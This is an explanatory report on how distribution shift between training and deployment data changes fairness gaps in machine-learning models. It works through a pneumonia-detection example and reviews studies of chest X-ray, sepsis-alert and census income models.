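# Handling bias from distribution shift between training and deployment data

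## What is distribution shift, and how does it make a model biased?

Distribution shift is any difference between the data on which developers train and test a machine-learning model and the data the model receives in use. Such differences are common and arise when, for example, a hospital buys new scanners, a disease spreads, or a bank takes on new kinds of customers. A shift usually makes a model less accurate, and it can also make the model unfair, because accuracy may fall mostly for one group of people. A model that made errors equally often for men and women during testing may make them far more often for women a year later or at another site.

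Suppose a city hospital builds a model f to detect pneumonia in patients who arrive at its emergency department. For each patient, the hospital records inputs X (age, temperature, blood oxygen and features of a chest X-ray), an outcome Y (1 if the patient turns out to have pneumonia, 0 if not) and a group A, which here is whether the patient lives in the city or the surrounding countryside but could also be sex or ethnicity. The model turns the inputs into a risk score f(X) between 0 and 1 and flags the patient for immediate treatment (Ŷ = 1) if the score is at least 0.5. The source data are the past records on which the hospital trained and tested f, and the target data are the data from the patients f scores from then on. The joint distribution P(X, Y, A) describes how often each combination of inputs, outcome and group occurs. Distribution shift means that this distribution differs between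 the source and target data.

### Kinds of shift

A developer can still rely on the parts of the joint distribution that stay fixed, so it matters which part has changed. If the hospital's patients grow older, more charts will show frail people with low oxygen, but any given chart will carry the same risk of pneumonia as before. This is *covariate shift*, in which P(X) changes but P(Y|X), the chance of the outcome given the inputs, does not. If instead a new virus spreads that causes fever and cough without pneumonia, the same chart will carry a lower risk of pneumonia than before, so P(Y|X) changes. This is *outcome shift*, often called concept shift or concept drift.

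In *label shift*, the outcome becomes more or less common while the inputs seen with each outcome, P(X|Y), stay the same. For example, a bad winter doubles the number of pneumonia cases, but the records of people with pneumonia look the same as before. If the outbreak stays in the villages, P(Y|A) rises only for rural patients, while P(X|Y,A) stays the same in both groups. Asiaee and Aryan (2026) study this case in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*; a plainer name than the one in their title is *prevalence shift within groups*. *Demographic shift* changes only P(A), the shares of the groups. This happens if the hospital takes over a chain of rural clinics and rural patients go from a tenth of arrivals to a third, but the patients within each group are no different from before. Most real shifts are *compound*, meaning that several of these parts change at once, as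 Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments*. For example, the takeover might happen during the bad winter.

Authors use "covariate shift" in two senses. In the loose sense, used in the survey *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* (2024), it means any change in P(X), whether or not P(Y|X) also changes. In the strict sense, P(Y|X) must stay the same. Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues define it this way in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), and this report uses the strict sense from here on. Barrainkua and colleagues also require P(Y|X,A) to stay the same, where A is the group a person belongs to. This matters when the mix of groups changes. If rural patients have a 30% risk and city patients with the same chart have a 20% risk, an influx of rural patients raises the pooled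 P(Y|X) although nobody's risk has changed.

The categories also overlap. A label shift usually changes P(Y|X) too: when pneumonia becomes more common, P(Y|X) rises for most charts by Bayes' rule. Label shift differs from the other categories in that P(X|Y) stays the same. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) notes that covariate shift and label shift can coincide unless covariate shift is defined to include a change in P(X|Y). Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, separate the two by the direction of cause. They use "covariate shift" for problems where the inputs cause the outcome, as when a card user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. "Prior probability shift", their term for label shift, applies where the outcome causes the inputs, as when a disease produces symptoms.

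### Four measures of fairness

Take 1,000 city patients and 1,000 rural patients from the hospital's source data, with pneumonia twice as common in the countryside.

| | City, pneumonia | City, no pneumonia | Rural, pneumonia | Rural, no pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 160 | 80 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 810 | 40 | 720 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 200 | 800 |

*Demographic parity* requires equal rates of positive predictions:

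P(Ŷ=1 | A=city) = P(Ŷ=1 | A=rural)

The model flags 17% of city patients (170 of 1,000) and 24% of rural ones, so it misses demographic parity by 7 points. Whether this is a fault depends on the setting. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers parity well suited to hiring or admissions, where a law may require equal proportions, and hard to justify for predicting who will reoffend. In diagnosis, parity requires a model to make errors when the groups' outcome rates differ. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, restate a bound under which the two groups' error rates in a model that satisfies parity must add up to at least the difference in their outcome rates, here 10 points. A perfect pneumonia detector would therefore violate parity.

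*Equalized odds* requires equal true-positive rates and equal false-positive rates:

P(Ŷ=1 | Y=y, A=city) = P(Ŷ=1 | Y=y, A=rural), for y = 1 and y = 0

Hardt and colleagues introduced equalized odds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). It allows the prediction to depend on the group only through the true outcome. The hospital's model meets this criterion because it flags 80% of pneumonia patients in both groups (80 of 100 and 160 of 200) and 10% of the other patients (90 of 900 and 80 of 800). Its false-negative rate, the share of pneumonia patients it fails to flag, is 20% in each group.

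*Predictive parity* asks that a positive prediction be equally likely to be right in every group:

P(Y=1 | Ŷ=1, A=city) = P(Y=1 | Ŷ=1, A=rural)

The model fails badly here. Pneumonia is present in 47% of the flagged city patients (80 of 170) and 67% of the flagged rural patients (160 of 240).

*Calibration* requires predicted risks to match observed frequencies within each group:

P(Y=1 | f(X)=s, A=a) = s, for every score s and every group a

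Calibration requires that three in ten patients with a score of 0.3 have pneumonia, in both the city and the countryside. Unlike the other three measures, it applies to the score itself, before anyone sets a threshold, as *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) emphasises. If the hospital gave every flagged patient the pooled risk of 0.59 (240 of 410), it would overstate the risk for city patients and understate it for rural ones. Chouldechova adds that a calibrated score can still fail predictive parity, because the scores above the threshold may be higher in one group than in the other.

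When the outcome is more common in one group, an imperfect model generally cannot meet all four conditions. In Chouldechova's equation, FPR = [p/(1−p)] × [(1−PPV)/PPV] × (1−FNR), p is the outcome rate, PPV is the share of positive predictions that are right, and FPR and FNR are the false-positive and false-negative rates. Groups with equal PPV but different p must therefore differ in at least one error rate. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a parallel result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. If scores are calibrated within each group, the groups can have the same average score among positives and the same average score among negatives only if their outcome rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

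### How a shift changes the gap

A *fairness gap* is the difference between two groups in one of these measures, say the false-negative rate. Write ΔM for the change in a group's measure from source to target. Then, by subtraction alone:

target gap = source gap + (ΔM for rural patients − ΔM for city patients)

The identity holds for every kind of shift and for any measure that can be calculated for each group. A shift that worsens results by 5 points in both groups harms both but leaves the gap unchanged. A model that was perfectly fair in testing becomes unfair if results change by different amounts in the two groups. The gap can also shrink, sometimes because results worsened more for the better-served group.

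A small disturbance is enough to drive the two changes apart. Let the emergency department buy thermometers that read slightly low, so that every patient's score falls by 0.05. Nobody's score has moved much, but patients who used to score between 0.50 and 0.55 now fall below the threshold, and the two groups need not contain equally many of them. Suppose they make up 2 of every 100 city patients with pneumonia and 15 of every 100 rural ones. The false-negative rate rises from 20% to 22% in the city and from 20% to 35% in the countryside, and the gap goes from 0 to 15 − 2 = 13 points. If nine in ten pneumonia patients come from the city, the overall false-negative rate rises only to 23.3%. A hospital that watches the overall figure will see a mild decline and may well decide to live with it. (The patients themselves are the same as ever, but a recorded 38 degrees now goes with a higher chance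 of pneumonia, so the thermometers have caused an outcome shift along with a change in P(X).)

Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, use the term *fairness drift* for changes over time in a deployed model's performance gap between subpopulations. They attribute it to shifts that differ between subpopulations and to model updates, which can widen the gap even when they improve average performance.

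### How a shift reaches one group

Training that minimises average error gives little weight to people who are rare in the source data, so a model may be less accurate for them even before the data shift. Vokinger, Feuerriegel and Kesselheim (2021), in *Mitigating bias in machine learning for medicine*, warn that a melanoma detector trained on images of white skin may fail on darker skin. Testing may not reveal this weakness, because small groups provide few cases to test on. In the US Department of Veterans Affairs surgical records that Davis and colleagues used, women accounted for 7.6% of the training year's cases, and the estimates of performance for women had wide confidence intervals. If the target data then include more patients from such a group, or patients less like the few in the source data, errors that were rare overall become frequent.

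Shift can also come from the equipment and habits of the places where a model operates. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) sort the causes of shift into changes in technology, in population and setting, and in behaviour. Their examples all come from medicine, with the figures in a supplement by Finlayson and colleagues.

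A model can learn a *shortcut*, a pattern that predicts the outcome in the source data but has no real link to it. One model for detecting hip fractures relied on the scanner's make and model and on the date of the X-ray order, and its performance dropped significantly when researchers matched patients on such variables. The specificity of a commercial melanoma detector (the share of harmless lesions it correctly cleared) varied by up to 40% depending on the ink marks that surgeons draw on skin. Such shortcuts hurt a group when its clinics use different scanners or mark skin differently.

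New software or medical tests can make a model perform worse even if it hasn't learned a shortcut. A model that predicted deaths in intensive care suddenly got worse when the hospital changed its record-keeping software, because the new system stored the same measurements in a slightly different form. Newer troponin tests, which detect a protein released by damaged heart muscle, come back positive in many conditions besides heart attacks, so a positive result no longer means what it did in older records. If only some clinics make such a change, only their patients are affected.

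The outcome may also become more common in one group. Asiaee and Aryan mention disease rates that rise faster in one population than in another, and economic conditions that affect loan defaults more in some groups than in others. Parikh and colleagues give the example of a new contraceptive pill, which would change women's disease rates but not men's. Such a prevalence shift changes some fairness measures but not others.

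Sometimes the way a disease is recorded changes while the disease itself stays the same. When US insurers moved from the ninth to the tenth edition of the international disease codes, one in six diagnostic categories abruptly changed in frequency by more than 20% in claims data on more than 18 million adults. New US billing rules for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, caused a 2.8-fold increase in recorded severe cases almost immediately, while recorded mortality among those patients fell, which suggests that hospitals had begun to give the diagnosis to milder cases. New criteria can also fit one group better than another, as Parikh and colleagues note, and then that group's recorded rate rises even though the disease has not become more common in it.

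These figures describe whole patient populations, so they show that these routes to harm exist but not how much of the harm falls on any one group. That depends on how unevenly the scanners, software and coding habits are spread across groups, which has to be measured case by case.

### Bias that needs no shift

A model can also be biased because the source labels are systematically wrong. Vokinger and colleagues recount the best-known case, a commercial algorithm that used health costs as a stand-in for health needs. Less money goes to black patients than to equally ill white patients, so black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. This bias would persist even if source and target were identical. The identity above cannot reveal it, because both gaps are calculated from the same faulty Y, and the algorithm could appear perfectly fair when tested against recorded costs.

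Sources differ on whether an unrepresentative training sample counts as distribution shift. Vokinger and colleagues treat it as a fault of data collection and keep "domain shift" for differences that appear once a model is in clinical use. Under the definition given here, it is a distribution shift, because the training data differ from the target population from the first day of use. Moreno-Torres and colleagues also list biased selection of training examples among the causes of shift.

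### The sepsis alerts of 2020

The Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used commercial product, warns hospital staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. The University of Michigan turned off its alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, because nurses said there were too many. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's, before and after the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases. Three weeks before the first case, the model raised alerts for 9% of patients a day (953 of 10,159). Three weeks after, it raised them for 21% (1,363 of 6,634). The number of alerts rose by 43% even though the number of patients fell by 35%.

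The proposed explanations involve different kinds of shift. Finlayson and colleagues call the alerts spurious and argue that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, which would be an outcome shift. Wong and colleagues point out that hospitals had cancelled elective surgery and that the remaining patients were sicker, which could explain the higher proportion of alerts with P(Y|X) unchanged. Both explanations may be true, and the alert counts can't be used to decide between them because Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts were correct. Davis and colleagues later wrote that the pandemic "disrupted the performance" of the model, but the counts don't establish that. None of these accounts compares groups of patients, so although the episode is good evidence of how quickly a shift can affect a deployed model, it doesn't show whether the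 model became biased.

### From dataset shift to fairness under shift

Statisticians and computer scientists worked on shift for years before anyone connected it to fairness. Hidetoshi Shimodaira defined covariate shift in 2000, and a 2009 volume by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues gave the wider field the name "dataset shift". According to its preface, textbook methods assume identical training and test distributions, but a spam filter can break that assumption because the spam may have changed by the time the filter is ready. In 2012, Moreno-Torres and colleagues found at least six names in use for the same basic idea. They also found contradictory definitions of covariate shift, including one in which P(Y|X) changes, and called the state of the terminology "a disservice to the field".

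The fairness measures above developed largely separately from work on distribution shift, and most early methods for enforcing them assumed that source and target data were alike. *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* includes a table of 26 methods, of which only three date from before 2020 and 11 handle only covariate shift. The oldest, from a 2018 paper by Nathan Kallus and Angela Zhou, reweights source data to handle covariate and outcome shift together. In 2019, Candice Schumann and colleagues followed with a method for transferring fairness to a population with different groups.

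## Do models that test as fair stay fair at a new site?

The evidence so far, mostly from chest X-rays, suggests that models that test as fair do not reliably stay fair at a new site. For *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR, a collection of 357,167 X-rays from Boston, and tested them on five other public collections: CheXpert from Stanford in California, NIH and SIIM from Bethesda in Maryland, PadChest from Alicante in Spain, and VinDr from Hanoi in Vietnam.

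Each model predicted one of four labels from an X-ray: fluid around the lungs (effusion), air around the lungs (pneumothorax), an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly), or "no finding", meaning no disease. The team compared groups by age (18–40 against 80–100), race (Black against white), sex, and race and sex together (Black women against white men). The four labels, four comparisons, six training methods, 12 parameter settings and three random starts give 4 × 4 × 6 × 12 × 3 = 3,456 models.

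The fairness gap was the difference in how often the model missed illness. For the three diseases, this was the difference in false-negative rates. For "no finding", it was the difference in false-positive rates, because a false positive there means the model called a sick person healthy.

Ordinary training, which minimises average error, left gaps of up to 30 points between age groups. Two other methods gave more weight to groups that were rare or on which the model did poorly. Two more, DANN and CDANN, trained a second network to predict the patient's group from the model's internal features, and trained the model to make that prediction fail. The last averaged the model's parameters over training. Several of these methods nearly closed the gaps on Boston data with little loss of accuracy, so a developer who tested only in Boston would have thought the problem solved.

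### Demographic information inside the models

Yang and colleagues suspected that the models were using signs of age, sex or race as shortcuts. An image model converts an X-ray into a list of numbers, called features, and then converts the features into a risk score. To test their suspicion, they froze the first step, discarded the second, and trained a simple logistic regression to predict the patient's group from the features. They scored this probe by its AUROC, which for two groups is the probability that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

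Models whose features revealed more about the group also had larger gaps. Across models, the correlation was 0.82 for age in the "no finding" task, 0.81 for age in cardiomegaly, 0.71 for race in effusion and 0.59 for sex in pneumothorax. As Yang and colleagues acknowledge, these correlations don't prove that the models based their predictions on demographic information, since a model can hold such information without using it.

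The study repeated these checks on 32,259 skin images and 6,800 eye images. The skin models had gaps below 2 points. The rate at which the eye models missed retinal disease differed by 43 points between ages 18–40 and 60–80, and by 3 points between the sexes. The skin and eye checks each used a single dataset, so the results on transfer to new sites apply only to chest X-rays.

### Accuracy carried over better than fairness

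For each of the 16 combinations of task and attribute, the team tested whether the models that did best in Boston also did best on the other five collections merged together. Accuracy in Boston was highly correlated with accuracy on the merged collections in every combination. The correlation between the fairness gap in Boston and the gap on the merged collections was negative in five of the 16 combinations, and positive but weak (below 0.5) in three more. It ranged from −0.50 for pneumothorax by race and sex together to 0.98 for effusion by age. Where the correlation is negative, a developer who picks the fairest model on the source data will tend to get one of the less fair models at the new site.

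Half of these combinations, the eight that involve race, compare only Boston with Stanford, because only MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert record race. In an opinion article, *AI without representation is just inequity at scale*, Tinco Aliaga, Tan and colleagues (2026) conclude more broadly that fairness measured during development may be "a property of the model-environment pair" more than of the model. They also cite a skin-image model whose gaps widened at a clinic in Colombia.

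Yang and colleagues then analyzed individual models using the identity from the previous section, in which the target gap equals the source gap plus the difference between the two groups' changes. One example goes in the opposite direction, taking a "no finding" model from Stanford (CheXpert) to Boston (MIMIC-CXR). On CheXpert, the model wrongly cleared sick women and sick men about equally often, with a gap of −0.1 points that was not statistically significant. On MIMIC-CXR, this false-positive rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men. The 3.1-point difference matches the reported target gap of 3.2 up to rounding.

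The model got worse for everyone, but nearly five times as much for women as for men. The source gap was already almost zero, so reducing it further could not have prevented this. Across a larger set of tasks and attributes, the unequal effect of the shift was again a significant part of the target gap. The subtraction shows which group the shift hurt more, but not which differences in the new data caused the harm. The collections differed significantly in almost everything tested, including disease rates and the images themselves.

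### Choosing a model without seeing the new site

A developer often has to choose a model before any data from the new hospital are available. Yang and colleagues compared eight rules for choosing on source data alone, after discarding models whose AUROC for the disease fell more than 5% below that of the best ordinarily trained model. They tested the rules in 42 settings, each a combination of target dataset, task and attribute. CheXpert supplied 16 settings, the three collections without race data supplied eight each, and SIIM, which has labels only for pneumothorax, supplied two. They judged each rule by how much wider the gaps of its chosen models were than those of an "oracle", which selects the model with the smallest gap on the target data.

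Selecting the model whose features revealed least about the patient's group worked better than selecting the one with the smallest source gap. When the team selected the model with the smallest source gap from each training method, DANN's models had the smallest average excess over the oracle. A plausible reason is that the effects of demographic shortcuts can offset each other in Boston but not elsewhere, and a model that barely uses those shortcuts is less affected by the change of site.

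The paper reports a P-value below 10⁻⁹³ for the comparison between the two rules. A value that small could not come from 42 settings; it appears to come from comparing 1,000 random resamples of the results. It is good evidence about the average difference across these five collections, but much weaker evidence about how the rules would compare at a new hospital.

Yang and colleagues caution that some demographic traits are real causes of disease, as sex is for breast cancer, and that a model should then rely on the trait as much as its true effect warrants. Race may affect disease indirectly, for instance through income, and that link can vary between places. They also found drawbacks to equal error rates. In the "no finding" task, models with smaller gaps in missed illness had larger differences in calibration between groups (a correlation of −0.85 for age) and lower average precision. Enforcing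 equal error rates can even make a model worse for every group.

### How much demographic information should a model keep?

Parikh and colleagues object to the idea that a model should hold no demographic information. On a Dutch tabular benchmark, they first widened the difference in outcome rates between groups by deleting half the positive cases in the group that had fewer. They then removed so much demographic information that a probe could barely tell the groups apart (its AUROC fell from 0.77 to 0.52), and the equalized-odds gap rose from 0.05 to 0.31. Making features look identical across groups enforces demographic parity, which causes errors when outcome rates differ. When they made the features alike only among people with the same outcome, the gap was 0.03.

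Removal worked better on their chest X-rays. On CheXpert, the same attempt to remove everything cut the gap from 0.10 to 0.05 for edema (fluid in the lungs) and from 0.09 to 0.05 for cardiomegaly, though matching within each outcome worked better still. Removal was less complete there, with probes still at 0.62 to 0.64, and Parikh and colleagues suspect that earlier successes also came from methods that failed to remove everything. They recommend keeping only as much as accurate and fair prediction needs. The winning rule of Yang and colleagues is similar, since it picks the least revealing model among those that are still accurate.

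*Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026) reports a similar benefit from partial removal in foundation models, which are large networks that developers adapt to many tasks. Askari and Golnari erased the information in the features that a linear classifier could use to recognise age, sex or race. On CheXpert, the gap in underdiagnosis between patients under 40 and the largest age group fell from 0.167 to 0.054 with one pretrained network and from 0.136 to 0.101 with another. But with the first network, the gap for patients over 80 changed sign, from −0.027 to 0.035. Askari and Golnari tried the erasure only on CheXpert. Models fitted to the NIH collection showed such a different pattern of gaps that they chose not to pool the two datasets.

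Adding demographic information back can also work. *FairREAD* (2024) describes a method that removes demographic information from the image features, then adds the patient's recorded attributes as a separate input. When trained on CheXpert and tested on MIMIC-CXR for two diseases, it was more accurate and fairer than the methods it was compared with. So whether a model uses demographic information may matter less than whether that use is controlled or left to whatever the network happens to learn.

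### Is the model at fault, or the threshold?

Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*. They built 117 chest X-ray classifiers, one for each combination of 13 findings and nine public image encoders (the networks that produce the features). They asked whether race groups differed in how well a model ranked patients, measured by AUROC, or in the errors it made when using a single threshold for all patients.

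| Test patients | Models with a significant race gap in AUROC | Models with a significant race gap in false-positive rate | Median gap in false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hospitals pooled | 40 of 117 | 117 of 117 | 21 points |
| MIMIC-CXR only | 0 of 117 | 107 of 117 | 12 points |
| CheXpert only | 0 of 117 | 54 of 117 | 6 points |

Pooling data from the two hospitals made the models look worse at ranking patients in some racial groups, because the hospitals had different racial mixes and a difference between hospitals looked like a difference between races. Within each hospital, no gap in ranking was significant, but false alarm rates still differed between groups. Groups with fewer false alarms also tended to have more missed disease, as happens when one group's scores are lower overall. Among MIMIC-CXR patients under 40 without the finding, the typical model raised a false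 alarm for 13% of Hispanic patients and 28% of white patients. Among those with the finding, it caught 50% of cases in Hispanic patients and 70% in white patients.

A network with random, untrained weights produced about the same false-positive gaps as the public encoders, and pretraining on racially balanced data didn't remove them. These results are evidence against attributing the gaps to what the encoders learned. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest that hospitals check the threshold for each group before they retrain a model, though they did not test any such correction.

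The results of Lotfinia and colleagues don't refute those of Yang and colleagues. Lotfinia and colleagues trained their classifiers on images from all the hospitals together, so neither hospital was new to the models. Their tests could also have missed modest differences. At MIMIC-CXR, a race gap in AUROC had to exceed roughly 0.08 to be significant, even before correction for the number of tests. Still, they found no significant race gap within either hospital in missed disease, the measure Yang and colleagues used for their three diseases. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from differences in which errors and groups the studies examined and how strict their tests were.

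### Biases that recur from site to site

A model that underserves a group at one site may well underserve it at another, even if fairness at one site does not predict fairness elsewhere. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied CheXzero, a model that learned from X-rays and their written reports without disease labels. On MIMIC-CXR, it wrongly cleared women, younger adults and Black patients more often than other patients. Similar disparities appeared on CheXpert, NIH and VinDr (by age and sex only on the last two). On a CheXpert test set of 666 images, its gaps were larger than those of three radiologists.

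Yang, Liu and colleagues examined 48 findings in PadChest, a dataset from Spain. The sex gap in missed findings exceeded 5 points for 31 of them, and the age gap exceeded 20 points for 45. The most extreme gaps deserve little weight because there were few patients in each group being compared. The largest sex gap, 24 points, was for a finding with 102 cases, and an age gap of 100 points was for one with 163.

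Sources disagree about sex differences in particular. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports better performance for men on CheXpert, NIH and PadChest. Lotfinia and colleagues found no significant sex difference in AUROC on CheXpert or NIH, and on PadChest they found a higher AUROC for women in detecting enlarged hearts. Age gaps are more consistent. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) also reports them across several vision-language models on MIMIC-CXR. The gaps by sex and race look smaller in that study, except that results for Asian patients vary widely in both directions.

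### Moving income models between US states

Outside medicine, most of the evidence comes from the US census. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) released prediction tasks based on American Community Survey data from every state for 2014 to 2018. In the best-known task, a model uses age, schooling, occupation and similar facts to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They trained a model on one state, tested it on the 49 others, and measured its accuracy and the demographic parity gap between white and Black people.

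Both could move in either direction, and Ding and colleagues called the results unpredictable. Group-specific thresholds that satisfied parity in the model's own state could violate it in another.

Using a model in a later year did less harm than using it in a different place. Models trained on nationwide data from 2014 lost a little accuracy by 2018, while their parity gap hardly changed, with or without a fairness correction. Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022) studied models for individual states over the same period in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* and found that the gap could grow. The two results are compatible if changes in different states partly cancel out in the national figures.

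Later benchmarks have mostly confirmed that fairness corrections made in one state work poorly in others. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) trained income models on data from 80,000 Californians and tested them on 11 states not used in development. Two standard remedies, training with an equalized-odds constraint and adjusting the predictions afterwards, exceeded the permitted fairness gap in all 11. The paper's own method, which aims for stability across such changes, came closest to the permitted level.

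In another California experiment, on who has public health insurance, *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems* (2026) reports that three existing fairness methods ended up very close to an uncorrected model in each of eight states. The methods achieved little even in California, where there was no shift, so the result is better evidence of weak methods than of failed transfer.

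In a more encouraging case, a model kept its accuracy for its worst-served group, on average, when it moved between states. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) compares income models within Arizona, Massachusetts and Michigan and then between them. A fine-tuned TabPFN model averaged 79.8% accuracy within states and 67.5% for its worst-served group. Between states, these figures fell to 78.1% and 64.3%. Fair-TabICL, which used examples balanced by group, averaged 79.9% and 76.1% within states and 79.5% and 76.2% between them. The comparison covers only three moves between states, and the two models differ in more than the balancing, so the balancing may not explain the difference in their results.

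## Which fairness measures survive which shifts?

Whether a fairness gap carries over depends on which part of the data changes and how the gap is measured. If an outcome becomes more common in one group, but people with and without it look the same as before, the gap in equalized odds carries over, while the gap in demographic parity usually changes. If hospitals redefine the outcome but their patients stay the same, the gap in demographic parity carries over and the gap in equalized odds usually changes. These results follow mathematically from their assumptions, but real shifts often break those assumptions.

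### Conditions for a gap to carry over

Let S = 0 for cases from the source data and S = 1 for cases from the target data. *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) lists conditions under which a fixed model has the same fairness gap in source and target data. It draws on *Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2019).

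The demographic parity gap carries over if the inputs are independent of S given the group:

P(X | A, S=0) = P(X | A, S=1)

In the pneumonia example, this means rural patients in the target data have the same mix of charts as rural patients in the source data, and likewise for city patients. The model decides from the chart, not the true outcome, so it flags the same share of each group as before. Suppose the hospital adopts a broader definition of pneumonia, so some patients who used to count as healthy now count as ill. The model still flags the same patients, so the demographic parity gap stays the same. The error rates can change, because some of the model's correct decisions have become misses.

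The equalized odds gap carries over if the inputs are independent of S given both the group and the outcome:

P(X | Y, A, S=0) = P(X | Y, A, S=1)

Here, among both rural and city patients, those with pneumonia must have the same mix of charts as before, and so must those without it. A bad winter that doubles the number of cases meets this condition if the new cases resemble the old ones.

Predictive parity and calibration depend on how likely the outcome is among people with the same prediction. The gap in predictive parity stays the same if, within each group, flagged patients are as likely to have pneumonia as before. The gap in calibration stays the same if, within each group, patients with the same score are as likely to have pneumonia as before. The table shows the results of applying these conditions to four simple shifts, where "Holds" means that the gap stays the same.

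| What changes | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | Predictive parity | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the sizes of the groups (demographic shift) | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| How common the outcome is in a group, while people with each outcome look the same (prevalence shift within groups) | Can fail | Holds | Can fail | Can fail |
| The mix of inputs in a group, while each input carries the same risk (covariate shift) | Can fail | Can fail | Can fail | Holds if every score is the patient's true risk |
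| The risk that goes with an input, while each group's inputs stay the same (outcome shift) | Holds | Can fail | Can fail | Can fail |

A fairness gap that stays the same after a shift may still be large, as a simulation by Singh and colleagues illustrates. Their model predicts flu from a patient's age group (child or adult), exposure to the virus and body temperature. The sites differ in their mix of ages and in whether patients report their own temperature or clinicians take it. A model with all three inputs lost accuracy as the sites grew more different. Dropping temperature kept accuracy steady, because age and exposure predicted flu equally well everywhere, but it increased violations of equalized odds.

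The model without temperature meets the condition for equalized odds, so its gap is the same at every site, but large. When Singh and colleagues added a fairness constraint during training at one site, violations stayed low at the others too. A developer therefore has to make the gap small at the source site and make sure it stays small at the others.

### When an outcome becomes more common in one group

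Asiaee and Aryan work out how a prevalence shift within groups affects each measure. Suppose a pneumonia model has a true-positive rate (TPR) of 0.8 and a false-positive rate (FPR) of 0.2 in both the city and the countryside, and 30% of patients in each group have pneumonia. Out of 1,000 rural patients, the model flags 380: 240 of the 300 with pneumonia and 140 of the 700 without it. The city figures are identical, so demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity all hold. An outbreak in the villages then raises rural prevalence to 50%, but rural patients with pneumonia still look the same as before, and so do those without it.

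Equalized odds still holds. A patient's score depends only on the inputs (and perhaps the group), so if the inputs of rural pneumonia patients have the same distribution as before, their scores do too, and 80% of them still score above the threshold. The same argument applies to patients without pneumonia. The model now flags 400 of 500 rural patients with pneumonia and 100 of 500 without it, so its true and false positive rates are still 0.8 and 0.2.

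The share of patients flagged, which Asiaee and Aryan call the acceptance rate, does change. Writing π for a group's prevalence, it is

acceptance rate = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR = FPR + π × (TPR − FPR)

Before the outbreak, the acceptance rate was 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38 in both groups. In the countryside it is now 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50, so there is a demographic parity gap of 12 percentage points even though the model has not changed. The better a model separates ill patients from healthy ones, the larger TPR − FPR is, and the more its acceptance rate changes with prevalence.

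Predictive parity fails too. The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged patients who really have pneumonia, is

PPV = (π × TPR) / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

It was 0.24/0.38 = 0.63 in both groups and is now 0.40/0.50 = 0.80 in the countryside. A flag therefore means something different for a rural patient than for a city patient. The acceptance rate rises in a straight line with prevalence, but the PPV follows a curve:

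| Rural prevalence | Acceptance rate | PPV |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0.7 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.97 |

Each step in the table adds 12 points to the acceptance rate, but successive steps add 32, 17, 10 and 7 points to the PPV. For this model, predictive parity is therefore most fragile when the outcome is rare.

Calibration breaks for the same reason. By Bayes' rule, the outbreak multiplies the odds of pneumonia for every rural chart by 7/3, because the prevalence odds have gone from 3:7 to 1:1. If the scores were calibrated before, a rural patient with a score of 0.3 now has a 50% risk, while a city patient with the same score still has a 30% risk.

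Equalized odds survives this shift, but the model now fails more rural patients. It still misses one in five rural pneumonia patients, but 100 in every 1,000 rural arrivals now have pneumonia, up from 60. The city figure is still 60, so the model misses more patients per 1,000 arrivals in rural areas than in the city. A hospital that tracks only error rates will not see this change.

Simulations match the formulas. In synthetic data, Asiaee and Aryan varied the prevalence in two groups and found that the equalized odds gap stayed near 0.03, while the demographic parity gap ranged from almost zero to more than 0.2. They also resampled Adult, a US census dataset, to give men and women different rates of high income. The uncorrected model's demographic parity gap was 15 points when the two rates were 20% and 25%, 19 points at 15% and 40%, and 22 points at 8% and 45%.

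Parikh and colleagues tested the same result on models trained to be fair in different ways. They trained the models on data with equal prevalence in both groups, then tested them on data with up to three-quarters of one group's positive cases removed. In a model trained for demographic parity, the parity gap grew from 0.02 to 0.19. In a model trained for equalized odds, the equalized odds gap fell from 0.05 to 0.03, but the parity gap grew from 0.01 to 0.32.

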